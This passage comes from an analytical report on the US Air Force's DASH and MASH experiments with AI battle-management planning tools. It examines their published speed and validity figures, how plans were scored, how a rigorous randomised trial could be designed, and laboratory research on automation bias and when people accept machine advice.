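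The 97 and 70 percent are the scores of the best planning tool in DASH 3 and one matching tool in DASH 2. They come from different problems, and nobody has published a figure for the first function, so the table illustrates how errors compound but doesn't predict MASH's results. The Air Force has not released the validity of MASH's finished plans. People working by hand make the same three decisions and their errors compound too, so a chain of tools at 91 percent might still be far better than the crew.

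The tools in MASH also passed on ranked lists, which makes the chain less likely to fail. If each of the 70 percent tools passes on three options instead of one, and the options fail independently, all three are bad only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Each step therefore produces at least one good option about 97 percent of the time, and the chain produces at least one sound plan in about 92 percent of taskings, compared with 34 percent when each tool passes on a single option.

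The crew now has 27 plans, but on average only about nine of them are sound. The lists have greatly raised the chance that at least one plan is good, but the share of good plans is still 34 percent, so someone still has to identify them. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a repeated fault like the one in DASH 2 could easily spoil all three options together.

A person checking between the tools would help more directly. If a battle manager caught and fixed two of every three errors after each step, tools with 70 percent validity would perform like tools with 90 percent, and the chain's validity would rise from 34 to 73 percent. Checking early also takes less time. Striking out "large warheads allowed" from a list of two effects takes a few seconds, while finding the same mistake in 27 finished plans could take many minutes. But three checks per tasking use up some of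 the time the software saves, and the Air Force has not said whether the MASH crews checked each step or only the final plans.

Neither remedy helps much when all three tools share bad data. If the clinic near the launcher is missing from the common database, every plan that uses a large warhead has the same fault. The battle manager may even be reassured that software from three companies agrees, although all three relied on the same incomplete data. If 10 taskings in 100 contained a fatal error of this kind, a chain that reached 91 percent on clean data would fall to about 82 percent.

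Shared bad data adds failures that tests on clean data did not measure, and asking for more options or a second tool's opinion no longer helps. Overlap between the tools' errors is not harmful in itself. If three tools failed on exactly the same 3 taskings in 100, the chain would have 97 percent validity, which is better than 91 percent.

Ohlund wants companies to help the programme use AI to tag its data better, according to Host (2026), in *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*. Tags are labels that let software find and interpret an item of data. Better tags would spare each company some of the cleaning that the winner of DASH 3 did for itself, though a wrong tag would reach every tool that uses the item.

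### The July 2026 sprint

The laboratory posted its call for the next sprint on 20 May, days after MASH was due to end. It offered up to $36,000 per company and about $216,000 in total, enough for six full awards. G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) notes that companies had to bring their own computers. According to Sweetspot's *Call 02 DASH* (2026), the laboratory was not buying a finished product. It planned to judge the software on its relevance, its contribution to the joint performance of people and machines, and its fit with the Transformational Model.

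It is not entirely clear which decision the July crews worked on. The call named "posture and sustain assets", meaning where to place forces and how to keep them ready. Henley's official account names no function, but one of Henley's photo captions mentions tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Those sound more like the 2025 functions. The event may have combined old and new tools.

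A Guardian led the crew, which also included Air Force battle managers. The organisers wanted to test whether command and control is essentially the same problem in every domain. Maj. Erik Murdock of the Space Force told Henley that "our decision-making challenges are identical". Frost said that the laboratory's data and observations confirmed this, since both airmen and Guardians must absorb large amounts of complex data and set priorities under time pressure.

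The claim is probably true, but it is general enough to apply to a hospital emergency department too. For software design, the differences between air and space operations matter more. A fighter can turn around, while a satellite follows its orbit and may not pass over the target for hours. Ohlund himself had said after MASH that the two domains have different timelines and distances. The Air Force has not published the workload data behind Frost's conclusion, and a mixed crew working well together does not show that one tool would serve both services equally well.

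Measurement was clearly better than in 2025. Software from the laboratory assessed both the baseline runs and the runs with the companies' tools, and showed operators and developers the results in real time. Ryan Hilliard, who leads command and control research in the directorate that wrote the software, called the results "process execution metrics". These probably include how long each step took and whether the crew finished it. Developers who see such numbers after every run can fix a slow step the same afternoon, but they may also be tempted to improve the numbers at the expense of the plans, unless somebody also scores the plans.

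The scenarios included geography, logistics and rules of engagement that changed during a run. A change of rules is a hard test for linked tools. For example, the commander might forbid all strikes within 500 metres of a clinic when the launcher is 300 metres from one. Every plan to destroy the launcher is then forbidden, only jamming is left, and the work has to start again from the new list of permitted actions. If the planning tool keeps using the old list, it will go on proposing strikes that are no longer allowed.

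### Scoring problems without a perfect answer

Henley's account contains no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on an opponent's choices, and that crews had to weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer".

Validity is much harder to score on such problems. For a simple strike, an assessor can check whether the weapon reaches the target, the fuel lasts and the rules allow it. Suppose instead that a crew has to choose a base for its tankers. From a forward island they can support 12 fighter missions a day, but only 2 if enemy missiles hit the airfield. From a base in the rear they can support 7 in either case. Both plans are workable and tactically sound, but the forward base gives more missions on average only if the chance of a hit is below 50 percent.

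An assessor who puts the chance at 30 percent expects 9 missions from the forward base and will prefer it, while one who puts it at 70 percent expects 5 and will choose the rear base. The chance can also change, because an enemy who spots the tankers on the island has more reason to fire at it.

If the assessors pass every workable plan, a tool that always proposes cautious plans can score 100 percent while giving up five missions a day. If they pass only the best plan, the score depends largely on their guess about the enemy. The assessors could test each plan against several enemy responses. They could also have several experts rate the plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them, and publish how often the experts agreed. The Air Force has not said how it scored the July plans.

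### Plans for further sprints and classified networks

*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), the official account of the July sprint, is dated 8 September. The Air Force had told SIGNAL Media that it planned three events for 2026. By early December it appeared to have reported only two, MASH and the July sprint, and the full analysis of MASH had not come out.

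The tools also seem to have stayed on unclassified systems. Lt. Col. Corey Ellsworth of the Cross-Functional Team told Henley that the whole framework was meant to let the Air Force move a proven tool to the classified networks that crews would use in a war. Col. Rowland Cardoni's Operational Response Team, which builds prototypes and runs experiments to ease the step from buying equipment to using it (Blumenstein, 2025), is looking for opportunities to move tools this way. Neither officer named a tool that had been moved.

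The orchestrator may make the technical part fairly easy, but the tools would need new tests with the real performance figures. A plan that was sound with the sprint's generic missile might fail with the real one because the target is out of range.

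## What the speed and validity figures do and do not show

The published speed gains range from fivefold to 400-fold, and most of that spread seems to come from differences in what people timed. The validity figures are harder to interpret because the Air Force has not said how many plans they are based on or who judged those plans.

### The speed claims on one scale

According to Claude's times for DASH 2, the tools produced ten options in eight seconds and the crews produced three in 16 minutes, so the tools were 120 times faster per batch. Per option, the tools took 0.8 seconds and the crews 320, which is the 400-fold difference that Breaking Defense calculated. The second figure is larger because the tools produced more options, but a crew that needs one good strike gains little from the seventh option.

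Col. John Ohlund put the speedup in the same sprint at only sixteenfold. That would cut Claude's 16 minutes to one minute instead of eight seconds, and the ten minutes that Senior Airman Besner Carranza remembered to about 38 seconds.

Several things could explain the gap. Ohlund may have averaged all seven teams, while Claude described one fast tool. Ohlund may have timed from the arrival of the tasking and Claude from the start of the computation, in which case most of the minute was spent reading in the message and the data. Or Ohlund's figure may include the time a person took to choose an option. The Department of War says the final runs compared crews alone with crews using the tools, and a minute is long enough for a person to look at a ranked list and pick the top entry.

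The two officers probably agree on roughly how fast the software itself runs. Ohlund's 6,000 solutions in an hour works out to one every 0.6 seconds, close to Claude's 0.8 seconds.

DASH 3's speed figures are also hard to reconcile. "Up to 90% faster" could mean 90 percent less time, which would cut the crews' 19 minutes to 1.9, or 1.9 times the speed, which would cut them only to ten. Neither fits Ohlund's other statement to Henley, that the tools produced plans in under a minute. That would save about 95 percent of the time or more, though "up to 90%" should describe the best case. Perhaps 90 percent was a round number, or perhaps the 1.9 minutes included loading the problem and reading the result.

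| Event | Comparison | Times faster | What the clock seems to have covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1 | Average decision time without and with tools | 7 | Crews using the tools |
| DASH 2, per batch (Claude) | 16 minutes and 8 seconds | 120 | Software alone |
| DASH 2, per option (Claude) | 320 seconds and 0.8 seconds | 400 | Software alone |
| DASH 2 (Ohlund) | Times not published | 16 | Unclear |
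| DASH 3, "up to 90% faster" | 19 minutes and 1.9 minutes | 10 | Unclear |
| DASH 3, "under one minute" | 19 minutes and less than 1 minute | More than 19 | Software alone |
| MASH | One tasking and five or six in about an hour | 5 to 6 | Crews using the tools |

Where the measured time clearly included human work, the gains are only five- to sevenfold, because people account for most of the time once the software needs only seconds. Crews then have much more to gain from better displays than from faster algorithms. For example, if reading and choosing take two minutes, a 16-minute job shrinks to just over two minutes, a 7.5-fold gain. Software that answered instantly would raise the gain only to eightfold, while a clearer display that cut reading and choosing to one minute would raise it to 14-fold.

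### The time it takes to check

The Air Force has not published how long a battle manager takes to check an option. Two minutes seems a reasonable assumption for a plan with a weapon, a route, a jammer and a tanker. At that rate, checking all ten of Claude's options would take 20 minutes, four minutes longer than the crews needed to write three of their own.

A battle manager doesn't have to check all ten options, and could start at the top and stop at the first sound one. If 70 percent of the options are sound, as they were for one vendor in DASH 2, this takes 1.43 checks on average (1 ÷ 0.7), or just under three minutes. With the software's eight seconds added, the crew is still more than five times faster than it was alone. This is close to Capt. Adam Sochia's estimate for MASH, although the tasks were different.

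If the battle manager stops at the first sound option, the commander has no others to choose from. To offer three sound options, as a staff normally would, the battle manager has to check about 4.3 on average, which takes nearly nine minutes and reduces the gain to less than twofold. The crews' own three options may not all have been sound, though, so someone should check them too. At the crews' 48 percent validity rate in DASH 3, a second officer would need about four minutes to find one sound option, on top of the 19 minutes the crew had already spent.

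These calculations assume a perfect checker. Choosing an infrared weapon for a cloudy day, Claude's example, is a fault that a busy person could miss. Suppose the 70 percent tool produces 100 options, and the checker passes all 70 sound ones but catches only half of the 30 faulty ones. Then 15 faulty options get through, and 82 percent of the accepted options are sound. If the checker catches four-fifths of the faulty options, only six get through, and the share rises to 92 percent.

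| Validity of the options | No checking | Checker catches half the faults | Checker catches four-fifths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48% | 48% | 65% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 92% |
| 97% | 97% | 98.5% | 99.4% |

A checker would have to catch about 93 percent of the 70 percent tool's faults to make that tool's output as reliable as the unchecked output of the 97 percent tool. That would be hard for somebody with four more taskings waiting, and the laboratory evidence on how people miss machine errors gives little reason to assume they would manage it.

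Careless checking also shortens decision times. With the 70 percent tool and two minutes per option, a perfect checker accepts a plan after 2.9 minutes on average. A checker who catches half the faults takes 2.4 minutes, because they reject fewer options, and one who catches none takes exactly two. An experiment that measured only time would rank the worst checker first and the perfect one last.

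### 97 percent against 48 percent

The comparison in DASH 3 is between the best of seven tools and what appears to be the combined figure for all the crews. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores exaggerates how good it is, because the top scorer tends to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose that all seven tools had a true validity of 85 percent and that assessors scored 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 93 percent, and in nearly three out of ten such comparisons at least one tool would get 29 or 30 plans right.

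Luck on this scale could make a good tool look excellent, but it couldn't raise a tool from 48 percent to 97 percent, so picking the best tool explains only a small part of the gap. There is also a decent argument for looking at the best tool, since the Air Force would buy that one, whereas it can't staff every shift with its best crew. But that tool should then be tested on a new set of problems, and the Air Force hasn't reported doing this.

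The Air Force has given no sample sizes, so the precision of the two percentages is unknown. For example, 29 sound plans out of 30 for the tool and 12 out of 25 for the crews would round to the published figures. The 95 percent confidence intervals (roughly, the ranges of true values that fit such results) would then be 83 to 99 percent for the tool and 30 to 67 percent for the crews, and the difference between them could be from about 26 to 67 percentage points. Even with samples this small, the tool would very probably be better than the crews under the conditions of the sprint, but "twice as often" could easily be wrong.

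The intervals may also be too narrow, because plans for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The number of problems therefore matters at least as much as the number of plans. At ten plans per problem, 30 plans would cover only three problems, and a tool that happened to suit those three might do much worse on a fourth.

Other fields have started to ask for such details routinely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, requires the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. The public accounts of DASH 3 cover those differences fairly well, thanks to Ohlund's frank interview with Breaking Defense, but do not give the number of people in the human baseline.

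### Who judged the plans

Nobody has said who the assessors in DASH 3 were, how many looked at each plan, or whether they knew which plans came from software. If they knew, they could have marked the software down because they distrusted machines, or favoured it because they wanted the programme to succeed. An assessor could also have failed a crew's plan for being incomplete even if its tactics were better than the software's. Software can print a fuel figure and a route for every aircraft, but a crew with an hour and a stressful scenario may write down the main idea and leave out the tanker.

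*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people and AI systems do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. DASH 3 gave both sides the same briefing, but the winning software worked from data its developers had cleaned, and the public accounts don't mention the format of the answers.

The judging procedure can change verdicts even when everyone is fair. Epstein (2026, *Thumb on the scale*) tested this on 378 player actions from nine games of a wargame-like exercise with AI referees. A die roll decided whether each action succeeded, and the referee set the number the roll had to reach. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and changed only how the referee arrived at that number. When an AI judge started from a number in a rulebook and could adjust it, rerunning the same judge changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes. When the judge set the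 number freely, rerunning it changed 14 to 16 percent.

These were AI judges, and experienced officers may be more or less consistent. The experiment also measured only how much the rulings varied, not which were right. But "viable and tactically valid" sounds more like free judgment than a rulebook. If the DASH 3 assessors were as inconsistent as Epstein's free judges, the difference between 97 percent for one tool and 90 percent for another might not mean much, though a gap of 49 points would be far less affected.

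Individual verdicts can also change while the total hardly moves. When a panel of four AI judges replaced the rulebook, 40 of the 378 outcomes changed, but most of the changes cancelled out and the number of successes moved by only eight. This is reassuring about the overall percentage but less so about which plans were faulty, which is what a developer needs to know. One of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and Epstein recommends reporting such counts beside every conclusion.

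### The order of the runs, and people with machines

In DASH 1, the crews worked without tools first, so practice favoured the later runs, when they had the tools. DASH 2 may have been different, since The War Zone reports that, at the end, crews without tools went "head to head" with crews using them. If these were separate crews working at the same time, practice would have helped both sides. The Air Force has not said how it divided the crews.

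The public accounts of DASH 3 do not show when in the two weeks the crews produced the plans behind the 48 percent figure. If the plans came from the opening run, the sprint compared people new to the problems with software that developers had spent up to two weeks tuning on practice versions of them. The same people might have scored 60 or 70 percent unaided by the last day, though that is a guess.

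The 97 percent also describes what the software recommended, not what a crew using it would have submitted. A crew could raise or lower that figure. If it spotted the three bad plans in every hundred and replaced them with its own, at 48 percent validity, the total would rise to about 98 percent. If it distrusted the software and replaced ten plans in every hundred more or less at random, the total would fall to about 92 percent. No published figure from DASH 3 shows which happened.

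Lt. Ashley Nguyen said some outputs were "about 80% solutions." Nguyen may have been using one of the weaker tools, but an assessor could also judge a plan workable when an operator still sees work to do on it. In that case, the time needed to finish the plan should be added to the tool's time before comparing it with the crews' 19 minutes.

### Sound plans and successful plans

A plan that assessors judge valid can still fail. Its aircraft may have enough fuel, its weapons may reach the target and its timing may make sense, but the enemy may respond in a way the planners did not expect.

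Researchers at other institutions have scored plans by simulating them instead. An early example with language models is the US Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), which used versions of GPT-4 that are now long out of date. Given a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units, the program wrote a course of action with one order for each unit. The researchers then ran the plan in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units.

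A plan earned ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the program and ran each plan ten times. The best version, which had received suggestions from a person, scored an average of 3.4 percent lower than a human expert and lost more friendly units. The comparison put the software at a disadvantage, because its units followed their opening orders to the end while the expert controlled units with a mouse and keyboard throughout.

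The program took seconds to write a plan and a few minutes once the commander's changes were included, so here too people accounted for most of the time. Goecks and Waytowich ran each version 50 times, but in effect they tested only five plans because the game, as they point out, is mostly deterministic, and repeating a plan gives nearly the same result.

Simulation allows plans to be compared without guessing whether they look sound, but the scoring rule itself contains judgments. Under COA-GPT's scoring, a plan that gets three more units over the river and loses three more keeps the same score, and a commander might well disagree. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, criticises scores based on enemy casualties or captured ground because they leave out legal and ethical limits. In the missile launcher case, a simulation that counts destroyed launchers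 and has no clinic on its map would reward using the destroyer's large cruise missile, which the rules forbid.

A more recent system allows a direct comparison of judgment with simulation. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated bombers and fighters attacking a target behind layered air defences. A language model, human experts and the simulation each ranked seven plans. The language model ranked Plan 2 fourth. The plan read well, but in the simulation its aircraft flew into the defenders' fire and suffered severe losses, and it came sixth. The experts also ranked it sixth, and their ranking differed from the simulation's only in swapping the top two plans.

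Seven plans is a very small sample, but the result is mildly encouraging for the Air Force's method, since experts in the field may be decent judges of which plans are better. But a commander can't learn from a ranking how often the best plan works. The system's own planner checks each plan against hard constraints, and its plans still succeeded in only 61 percent of simulated attacks. Something similar could be true of DASH 3, where 97 percent of the best tool's plans were sound but nobody has published how many would have succeeded.

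The success rate depends heavily on the simulated enemy. On the easier setting, plans written by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time against defenders controlled by another general-purpose language model. Against defenders that had learned to predict the attackers' paths, the success rate was 48 percent. Testing against a single simulated opponent can produce a very misleading score, so a good test needs several.

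Simulation can also help show whether a better plan exists, which a pass mark does not. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, looked for the best way to place up to 16 platoons at 14 locations, which allows about two quintillion arrangements. Their program starts with 256 arrangements, simulates the battles, then keeps the better arrangements and varies them. With ten platoons, it needs to evaluate only about 4,500 arrangements.

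The Swedish program scores each arrangement by how much fighting strength both sides lose, using tables from US Army manuals. It ignores terrain and weather, so the infrared weapon from DASH 2 would score as well under cloud as in clear weather. A simulation can only penalise faults it was built to represent, so it doesn't remove the need for an expert who knows what it leaves out.

### The case for quick sprints

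The programme's officers could fairly reply that the sprints are mainly meant to produce software requirements and were never meant as clinical trials. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the team was examining two hypotheses. The first was about better decisions, and whether industry already had tools the Air Force could quickly buy and use. The second was whether the Transformational Model works as a reference for building such tools.

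For these purposes, a list of faults is more useful than a precise percentage. Once the organisers know that a tool can fail to account for cloud, they can add weather to the next requirement, whether the tool's validity was 65 percent or 75. Developers in a sprint can also change their code every day in response to operators, which they couldn't do in a careful trial because the code has to stay fixed. They probably learn more from two weeks of fast changes than they would from two weeks of measurement.

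The direction of the speed result is also convincing. The tools were faster for three different decisions and again when linked in MASH, with different crews and several companies. Practice can't explain how software lists ten options in eight seconds. It probably doesn't explain all of the sevenfold gain in DASH 1 either, because the crews were already trained battle managers, and people who know their job rarely become seven times faster at it in two weeks. Crews with these tools therefore probably decide faster than crews without them, even if the true factor is three or four instead of seven.

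The evidence that the tools also make better plans is weaker, because it consists of a single pair of percentages from one sprint and one tool. Ohlund nevertheless cited those percentages to Henley as evidence of AI's potential to improve "the speed and accuracy of the decision-making process", and a reader who decides on budgets could easily mistake them for a measurement of what crews achieve with the tools.

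### A trial that would settle the matter

A fairly ordinary randomised trial of the finished software, held after a sprint, could remove much of the uncertainty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 guidelines for such trials from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Several apply here. The organisers should freeze the software version and make sure that unaided crews don't use AI. They should also randomise whole crews, because members of a crew influence each other.

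To separate the value of the AI planning tool from that of cleaned, searchable data, each crew would work under three conditions: the ordinary briefing, the cleaned data, and the cleaned data plus the tool. A random draw would decide the order of the conditions and which problems each crew gets.

The random order keeps crews' improvement between sessions from distorting the measured benefit of the tool. Suppose an unaided crew needs 20 minutes per problem in its first session and 12 in a later one, while a crew with the tool needs five minutes at first and three later. The tool makes crews four times faster in either session. If every crew works unaided first, the comparison is between 20 minutes and three, and the gain appears to be almost sevenfold. If half the crews start with the tool, the averages are 16 minutes and four, which gives the correct factor of four.

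Timing should run from when the tasking arrives until the crew settles on a plan. At least two assessors should score the plans, all presented in the same format, without knowing their source. Simulating the plans against several opponents would also give an estimate of how often they succeed. Scoring the software's unedited recommendations on the same problems would show whether the crews improved on them. Mixing a few deliberately faulty recommendations in with the good ones would show how many faults the crews catch.

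The table shows roughly how many plans each condition of the trial would need for an 80 percent chance of passing a significance threshold of 0.005, if every plan comes from a separate problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses this strict threshold for new claims. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a result that passes it only once in 200 trials.

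| True validity in the two conditions | Plans needed in each |
| --- | --- |
| 48% and 97% | About 20 |
| 48% and 70% | About 135 |
| 90% and 97% | About 350 |

If the gap is as large as the DASH 3 figures suggest, confirming it would take very little work, but showing that one good tool is better than another would take far more. The number of plans needed would be somewhat higher than these estimates, because plans from the same crew resemble each other. Still, at 19 minutes per problem, even 135 unaided plans would take only about 43 hours of crew time, or a little over seven hours for each of six crews.

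## Laboratory experiments on when people accept machine advice

Researchers have run experiments in which some of a machine's advice is deliberately wrong, though on simpler tasks than planning an air battle. On average, people do better with AI than on their own, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. If a tool is very good, a crew may therefore make its plans worse by correcting them.

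### Calibrated trust and its two failures

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, used "misuse" to mean relying on a machine where it doesn't work well and "disuse" to mean rejecting help it could have given. They argued that trust matters because it guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand fully. A battle manager is in this position when using software that compares hundreds of combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes.

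*Deciphering Automation Transparency* defines misuse of a decision aid as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. The tendency behind misuse is automation bias, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide into errors of commission and omission. A crew makes an error of commission if it accepts the software's recommendation of an infrared weapon even though the forecast shows cloud. It makes an error of omission if it overlooks an enemy ship because the software raised no alert.

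Researchers call the opposite failure under-reliance. They call it algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is better than their own judgment.

A person reviewing a tool's plans adds something only by telling sound plans from faulty ones better than chance. Calibrated trust therefore takes more than accepting plans as often as the tool is right. If a battle manager accepts 70 percent of the plans from a tool with 70 percent validity, but picks them at random, then out of 100 plans the battle manager will on average accept 21 faulty ones and reject 21 sound ones, for a total of 42 mistakes. Accepting every plan would lead to only 30.

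### When to accept a recommendation

Whether to accept a plan depends on the chance that it is sound and on what happens otherwise. Suppose that a sound plan gains G compared with doing nothing, and a faulty one loses L. If p is the chance that the plan is sound, accepting it brings an average result of

pG − (1 − p)L

This is better than doing nothing when p is greater than L/(L + G).

In the missile launcher case, G is the safe passage of the transport aircraft, and L might be a hit on the clinic or the loss of two fighters. If L is nine times G, the required validity is 90 percent. A tool with 97 percent validity meets that threshold, but one with 70 percent does not. If a faulty plan only wastes a few bombs and L equals G, the threshold falls to 50 percent and both tools meet it.

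The answer changes again if the alternative is the crew's plan, assumed to be valid 48 percent of the time, as the DASH 3 crews' plans were. In the table, a sound plan scores one point and a faulty plan scores minus nine.

| Choice | Average result in points |
| --- | --- |
| Plan from a 97% tool | +0.7 |
| Plan from a 70% tool | −2.0 |
| Crew's own plan, 48% | −4.2 |
| Doing nothing, if that is harmless | 0 |
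| Doing nothing, if that costs three points | −3.0 |

If doing nothing is harmless, the commander should reject both the 70 percent tool's plan and the crew's. If doing nothing loses three points, because the launcher might shoot down the transport, the 70 percent plan is better than waiting, but the crew's plan is still worse than waiting. If the commander has to choose one of the two plans, the tool's is better as long as its chance is above 48 percent.

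This assumes that a faulty plan loses the same number of points whoever wrote it. If the crew's typical mistake were a badly placed tanker, which loses four points, and the software's typical mistake lost nine, the crew's plans would lose 1.6 points on average. They would be better than the 70 percent tool's plans, although fewer of them are sound.

Rejecting good advice can also be sensible. When L is nine times G and waiting is harmless, accepting one faulty plan is as bad as rejecting nine sound ones, so a careful commander should reject some sound plans to stop a faulty one. An experiment that counts both mistakes equally would make this commander look worse than a reckless one.

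The hardest part is knowing p, because a tool's validity is an average over past cases and the commander has to decide about one. If a tool's plans are sound 99 percent of the time in clear weather and 79 percent of the time under cloud, and one target in ten is under cloud, its validity is 97 percent. A commander who knows only that average will accept the tool's plans on a cloudy day, when they are well below the 90 percent bar. If the next war is in a cloudier region, with half the targets under cloud, the average also falls below the bar, to 89 percent.

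A tool that is weak overall can also be reliable on some taskings. If half its taskings are simple strikes, and it is right on 95 percent of those and 45 percent of the rest, its overall validity is 70 percent. A commander could still safely use it for simple strikes.

Crews can't learn these percentages quickly from experience either. A tool that is right 97 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance of getting its first ten plans right, but one that is right 90 percent of the time still has a 35 percent chance. Ten good plans in a row are weak evidence that a tool is one of the best, and crews who see few plans under cloud will learn even less about how accurate the tool is in those conditions.

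### People with AI compared with either alone

The broadest evidence on what people add to a machine's work comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together.

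The differences are expressed as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But the combination scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By 26 October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). They did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), so this loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

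Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the loss figure depends on a small and perhaps unusual group of experiments. Results varied widely between experiments, and neither average predicts what a particular crew would do with a particular tool.

A team can do worse than its software by replacing valid plans. If a tool's plans are valid 97 percent of the time, a crew whose own plans are valid 48 percent of the time gains only about 1.4 valid plans per hundred by replacing all three faulty ones. The crew loses about half a valid plan, on average, each time it replaces a valid one by mistake, so three such mistakes outweigh the gain.

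With a 70 percent tool, the crew can make many more mistakes and still gain overall. If it catches only half of the 30 faulty plans, it can wrongly replace 13 sound ones. It can make even more mistakes when it can drop a plan without replacing it and waiting is harmless. If each faulty plan counts for nine points, catching the 97 percent tool's three faulty plans is worth as much as 27 sound plans.

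Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. For the Air Force, this might mean that the battle manager checks conditions the software has no data on, such as today's cloud, and leaves the fuel calculations to the software. People also improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI's output came with an explanation. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments with divided work or explanations may differ from the others in other ways too.

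### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias in a military task with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

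In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. The experiment measured participants' actual reliance on the advice, and a questionnaire separately measured their trust in AI.

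Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rates combine changes towards right answers with changes towards wrong ones, so they show how often each group followed AI advice but not how often it was wrong to do so.

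In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. The confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3 percent, do not overlap.

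Skill may explain part of the difference. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested, but a cadet should demand more from one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

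Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but admit they can't prove it. The training wasn't randomly assigned, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training would improve a given crew's decisions.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Both kinds of adviser were right equally often by design, so the stronger description raised acceptance without helping the cadets tell right advice from wrong. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as good calibration, which it would be in real service if the description were true.

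The figures for under-reliance are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent. For the cadets, this is 229 of 516 trials. Only about half of the 516 would have had correct advice, so the cadets would have rejected it almost nine times out of ten. The count seems to include cadets who chose the correct answer from the start and had nothing to change.

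### Explanations and transparent displays

A larger military study found a different form of under-reliance on machine advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

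High stakes may have widened the gap between acceptance of human and machine advice by raising the confidence people require before they act on either. Suppose an officer thinks human intelligence is right 95 percent of the time and the software 85 percent. If officers need to be 50 percent confident to approve a strike, this one will approve strikes based on either source. If possible civilian deaths raise that threshold to 90 percent, the officer will approve only strikes based on human intelligence, despite trusting the software as much as before.

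The experiments measured decisions about imagined strikes, which is closer to actual reliance than a questionnaire about trust. In *AI for Military Support*, the security expert Schneier (2026) reprints the abstract, which concludes that explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account reports whether participants approved more of the right strikes and fewer of the wrong ones. The evidence here is that explanations changed acceptance. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

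Explanations can also do harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which teams sometimes followed explained advice blindly. In a sprint, a tool's explanation could correctly state that a weapon is in range, spares the clinic and arrives in time, but omit the cloud because the tool's data did not include weather. The explanation would then make a faulty plan more persuasive. A note on the screen that weather was not considered would be more useful.

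The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested a related remedy, a display that shows what the automation is doing and why. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators handle several tasks at once on a simulator. Software estimated their workload and either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance through the aviators' behaviour.

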